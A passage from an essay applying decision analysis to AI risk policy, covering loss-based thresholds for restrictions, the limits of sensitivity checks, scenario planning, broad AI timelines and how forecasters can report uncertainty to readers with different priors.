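Suppose a government can remove the risk of extinction from AI by imposing a restriction. Imposing it needlessly has a loss of 1, and failing to impose it when the danger is real has a loss of 200. By the threshold formula, the government should impose the restriction if the risk is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. A government that declines is acting as though the risk is lower than that. The median superforecaster in the tournament would agree that it is lower, but the median AI expert would not.

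A commenter on the essay made a similar point. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and the commenter asked how they can be confident about that if the risk is too uncertain to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The commenter thought that policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

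Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit other people's freedom, and that a state should not limit it on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious principle, especially for a restriction on open models, whose users would give up something definite for a benefit they cannot check. But a decision analysis would represent it as a larger loss from needless coercion. If that loss is 10 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 4.8%, and the government should hold off even if it accepts the median AI expert's estimate. It would still be relying on a judgement that the risk is below 4.8%.

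Critics have a stronger case against using extreme losses in these analyses. If extinction counts as the loss of everyone who might ever be born, the probability needed to justify drastic action is practically zero, and almost any forecast exceeds it. They compare this to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes belief in God rational. Better forecasts would not solve this, because a perfectly measured risk of 0.01% would lead to the same conclusion.

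In *We're all going to die?* (2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky lists some of the estimates circulating that September, including 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and 10–25% from Amodei. Gunitsky thinks they create an illusion of precision, because there are no past cases from which to build a distribution, but he accepts them as statements of personal confidence. Savage understood all probabilities that way. A Bayesian can therefore agree with the criticism and still do the calculation, as long as they state whose confidence the result reflects.

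Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, points out that the US government has required insurers for years to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The insurance requirement shows that institutions can work with rough figures for rare events, but it is a better model for cyberattacks than for extinction, because insurers have at least some past attacks to learn from.

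Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a better estimate of the risk alone would not show. Asteroid risk has a clear baseline, the risk if people do nothing, but AI risk doesn't, because companies make their systems more controllable even without a policy in order to sell them. Sarma and colleagues agree that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to show whether a given action would change that chance, and they want forecasters to answer conditional questions instead. Jones and Gan include the effect of safety work in their models, but their figures for it are at least as uncertain as the risk itself.

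Narayanan and Kapoor have since argued, in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), that AI is a "normal" technology, a category in which they include electricity and the internet. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, and plan to test regularly whether it can, but they expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects on society. They argue for making society more resilient and criticise those who rely mainly on slowing AI progress. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier advice to prefer policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates.

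### What a sensitivity check can miss

Varying the probabilities seems a natural response to doubts about them. If the same policy is best at 0.38% and at 12%, policymakers can choose it without first settling the probability. However, this check covers only what the analyst varies.

The best action may not be among those the analysis compares. When the laboratory chose between acting now and waiting, the break-even damage from an early arrival was D = 100. Suppose it could also release its model only to vetted customers, which adds a loss of 4 but prevents 80% of the damage. With a 10% chance of early arrival, the expected loss is 10 for acting, 0.1D for waiting and 4 + 0.02D for the limited release. The limited release is therefore best for every D between 50 and 300. At D = 100, where the other two options tie at 10, its expected loss is 6. An analyst who compared only acting and waiting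 would recommend the wrong action throughout that range, even with the correct break-even value.

All the loss functions in a check may also omit the same consideration. For cost ratios k between 3 and 12, the best safeguards date was always between month 9 and month 15, and month 12 had a regret of at most 0.9. Suppose the laboratory won't settle the design of its next system until month 18, and any safeguards it finishes before then will need rebuilding, which adds as much loss as being ten months early. Month 18 is then the best date for every k from 3 to about 9.5, and the regret of month 12 at k = 3 rises from 0.6 to 10. Testing more values of k would not have revealed this, because the loss functions would still have left out rebuilding.

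Published estimates can change what they forecast. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts of rapid progress attract money and talent, which may speed progress up. Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate, became a target for the chip industry. Forecasts of danger can instead lead people to prevent it. Suppose officials will require a safeguard if the published risk is above 10%, and the safeguard would cut the risk from 20% to 5%. If a forecaster publishes 20%, the officials act and the risk falls to 5%, but if the forecaster publishes 5%, they do nothing and it stays at 20%. No single number can be right, so the forecaster should publish both the 20% risk without the safeguard and the 5% risk with it. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) describes this problem and a drawback of the solution,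 which is that nobody can score a forecast that assumes no precautions once somebody has taken them.

Whoever assigns the losses in an analysis may not bear them. In the first example of a dangerous model, the laboratory lost 1 from a needless safeguard and 9 from a missing one. With a 5% chance of danger, it chose not to add the safeguard. It would choose the same for any loss from a missing safeguard below 19, so its analyst could report that the decision is robust to a doubling of the damage. But if outsiders would lose another 90, the total loss is 99, and the chance of danger that justifies the safeguard falls from 10% to 1%. The people most exposed to an attack would want the safeguard, but the analyst did not consult them. A government can make the opposite mistake by overlooking the harm its safeguards do to others. Sarma and colleagues warn that badly designed regulation can favour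 large companies over start-ups and discourage research, a loss that nobody will be able to count.

Errors in the structure of a model are harder still to detect. Every run of a sensitivity check shares that structure, so an error in it affects all the runs at once, and they can agree with each other however wrong they are. Let q be the probability that the structure is wrong. The full advantage of waiting over acting is

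$$(1-q)\,\Delta_{\text{in}} + q\,\Delta_{\text{out}}$$

where Δ_in is the advantage if the model is right and Δ_out is the advantage if it is wrong. At D = 60, waiting is better by 4 inside the model. If q is 5%, the recommendation reverses once acting would be better by more than 76 in the cases the model gets wrong. Extra runs provide no information about q or Δ_out. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related point: no model can estimate the probability that it is itself wrong.

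The true explanation may also be missing from the analyst's list of possibilities. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* suggests that this is common in AI, and cites the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation that failed to foresee the rise of large language models. The best protection is evidence from outside the model, such as a comparison of its past forecasts with what happened, or a second model from a team with different assumptions. Sarma and colleagues found little of either. A single team or person usually produced each influential model, and independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce them.

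### Planning without a single forecast

An analyst who distrusts any single probability can use a set of them, as in robust Bayesian analysis. For example, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates runs from 0.25% to 12%. If failing to impose the restriction is 1,000 times as bad as imposing it needlessly, the threshold for acting is 0.1%, so the government should act at every probability in the range. If it is only 5 times as bad, the threshold is 16.7%, so the government should not act at any probability in the range. At 200 times, the threshold of 0.5% falls inside the range, so the government needs an additional rule, such as minimax regret, to decide.

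Sarma and colleagues prefer scenario planning. Defence planners, for example, prepare for an invasion of Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and need more preparation. For AI, this would mean planning for several possibilities, including very fast progress, and building institutions that can adapt when events don't follow any of the plans.

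Scenario planning avoids a long argument about probabilities, but it can't show how to divide a budget between scenarios. It also depends on probabilities more than it appears to. A plan that costs 5 and prevents a loss of 200 is worth having only if the scenario has at least a 2.5% chance of happening, so a planner who decides to pay for it has already made a rough estimate of that chance. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* argues that scenarios could be worse than forecasts, because they may assume even more strongly that the planner knows how events could unfold, and may offer no way to notice that every scenario is wrong.

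The philosopher Toby Ord still uses probabilities but spreads them over a much wider range of dates. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord argues that when well-informed experts disagree this much, nobody should be confident in a narrow range. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Even Kokotajlo, known for short timelines, has a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to beyond 2050.

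Ord warns against two ways of misusing this uncertainty. One is to pick whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as though it won't. The other is to wait until the uncertainty is resolved, when it will probably be too late to do much. Ord thinks governments should put extra effort into preparing for early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk should also do more work whose benefits come slowly, such as founding a research field.

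A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect. Ord puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within that time at one in five, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. It is worth writing if it would do at least 1.25 times as much good as a quick project if transformative AI didn't arrive first. Under Kokotajlo's distribution, the chance is more than one half, so the book would have to do more than twice as much good. Ord also notes that work on AI safety may be worth more now, while few people do it, in which case the book would have to do even more good to be worth writing.

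With such a broad distribution, the loss function matters even more. Under the unequal linear loss with k = 1, a planner who accepted Ord's distribution would prepare safeguards for 2038, about twelve years away. With k = 9, the planner would prepare them for Ord's 10% quantile, only three years away. A broad distribution is also hard to prove wrong, because almost any news in the next few years would be consistent with an interval from 3 years to 100.

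Sarma and colleagues look for policies that don't require a precise date. They sort policies by how much they depend on timelines and suggest different signals for different kinds of action.

| Policy | When to act | Assumption about timing |
|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise, tests of AI systems, tracking of trends | Now | Useful on any timeline |
| Support for research, infrastructure and talent | Continuously | Useful on any timeline |
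| Security and safety measures | When a system shows a dangerous capability, even before release | The shorter plausible timelines |
| Help for displaced workers | When effects on jobs appear, with the systems built beforehand | Disruption takes years |
| Aggressive near-term safety requirements | Only if arrival seems close | Short timelines |

This is a sensible way to start, because a government can begin on the first two rows while people still disagree about dates. It still has to decide how much to spend on them, since a policy can be useful on every timeline and still cost too much. The advice to plan security around short timelines also depends on a loss function. Sarma and colleagues judge that being caught unprepared is substantially worse than building tests too early, which amounts to choosing a high k. They admit that under the shortest credible timelines many of these preparations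 would come too late.

They recommend setting clear triggers for rethinking a plan, such as AI systems being able to finish software projects of several weeks on their own. With the 50% time horizon at about one working week in November 2026, two weeks is only one doubling away. Yet they advise against making responses automatic, because thresholds are hard to define in advance and AI has already passed many of them without much change in policy. This keeps officials flexible but also lets them explain away each signal, so an agency should at least promise to publish its reasons when AI passes a trigger and the agency does nothing.

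### Reporting to readers who disagree

A published forecast has many readers, and the analyst can't know all their priors and losses. Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty via Approximate Posteriors*, study what to report to them. They assume that readers agree on how the data depend on the unknown quantity θ but may have different priors for θ. Let π* be the analyst's posterior and w(θ) the ratio of a reader's prior to the analyst's. The reader's own posterior is then

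$$\pi(\theta \mid D) \propto w(\theta)\,\pi^*(\theta \mid D)$$

Each reader can therefore reweight the analyst's posterior and apply their own loss function, with the same result as if they had seen all the data. Suppose the laboratory publishes its ten draws. At D = 60, a reader who accepts them should wait. A reader whose prior gives twice as much relative weight to arrival within the year doubles the weight on the 9-month draw, which raises its probability to 2/11, or 18%. Waiting then has an expected loss of 10.9, compared with 10 for acting, so this reader should act, and a recommendation to wait published without the draws would have misled them.

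Short summaries can do measurable harm. Andrews and Shapiro compare the true posterior with the distribution that readers would infer from the summary, using the curves F and G that give the probability of a value up to t under each. Their distance adds the largest gap in each direction:

$$d = \max_t\,[F(t)-G(t)]_+ + \max_t\,[G(t)-F(t)]_+$$

The subscript + means that a negative gap counts as zero. If losses range from 0 to λ and the audience is varied enough, the summary gives some reader a regret of at least λd.

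The lognormal curve for the arrival date shows how this can happen. Suppose the analyst publishes only its mean and standard deviation, and readers assume a normal distribution that starts today. The distance d is then 0.21. A firm will lose 1 if the capability arrives between month 6 and month 29, and can buy full protection for 0.4. It would calculate a 38% chance of the loss from the summary and decline the protection. The true chance is 60%, so the firm's regret is 0.2.

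Andrews and Shapiro checked 81 estimates from 14 economics papers published in 2021 and found a distance above 0.1 for 72% of them. The distance also depends on which quantity the analyst reports. In an experiment on phone calls that encouraged people to vote, it was 0.005 for the effect of a call on turnout but 0.052 for the cost per extra vote, which is the cost of a call divided by that effect. A doubling time is also a constant divided by a growth rate, so an estimate with a standard error may describe the growth rate well but the doubling time badly.

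The theorem covers only part of the dispute about AI because it assumes that readers agree on how the data relate to θ. Readers who doubt that software tasks measure dangerous capabilities disagree with others about that relationship. In simple cases, a reader can include the doubt in the loss function, for instance by assuming that tests overstate real ability by a fixed factor. For deeper disagreements, the analyst should publish separate draws from each model of AI progress. The theorem also requires losses to have an upper limit. If that limit is the loss from extinction, regret can be enormous even when the distance is very small.

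### What a usable report would include

People interpret the same probability differently. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a 15% estimate of doom as techno-optimistic, while Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word only for an estimate about a thousand times smaller. A break-even value is easier to use because readers can compare it with their own estimates. For the choice between full safeguards, a limited release and waiting, the laboratory could publish its draws with the following table.

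| Item | What the laboratory would report |
|---|---|
| Actions | Full safeguards for 10, limited release for 4, or waiting |
| Chance of early arrival | 10% from the ten draws, 14.3% from the lognormal curve |
| Losses | Damage D of 40 to 400 from an unprotected early arrival, counting only the laboratory's own losses |
| Break-even values | Limited release is best for D from 50 to 300 at a 10% chance, and from 35 to 210 at 14.3% |
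| Largest regret | 5.4 for the limited release, 6.0 for full safeguards, 47 for waiting |
| Omitted factors | Harm to outsiders, reactions of rivals, effects of publishing the forecast |

The regrets cover both probabilities and the whole range of D. Waiting could be a serious mistake, while the other two options have similar regrets. For a reader who is confident that D is above 300, full safeguards are better, even though the limited release has the smallest worst-case regret.

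For each omitted factor, the laboratory should state which action the factor would favour and, where possible, how large it would have to be to change the choice. Both precautions are less valuable if rivals would release a similar model anyway. Harm to outsiders makes full safeguards more valuable and could easily determine the choice. If outsiders would lose nine times as much as the laboratory, the total damage ranges from 400 to 4,000, and full safeguards are best throughout that range.
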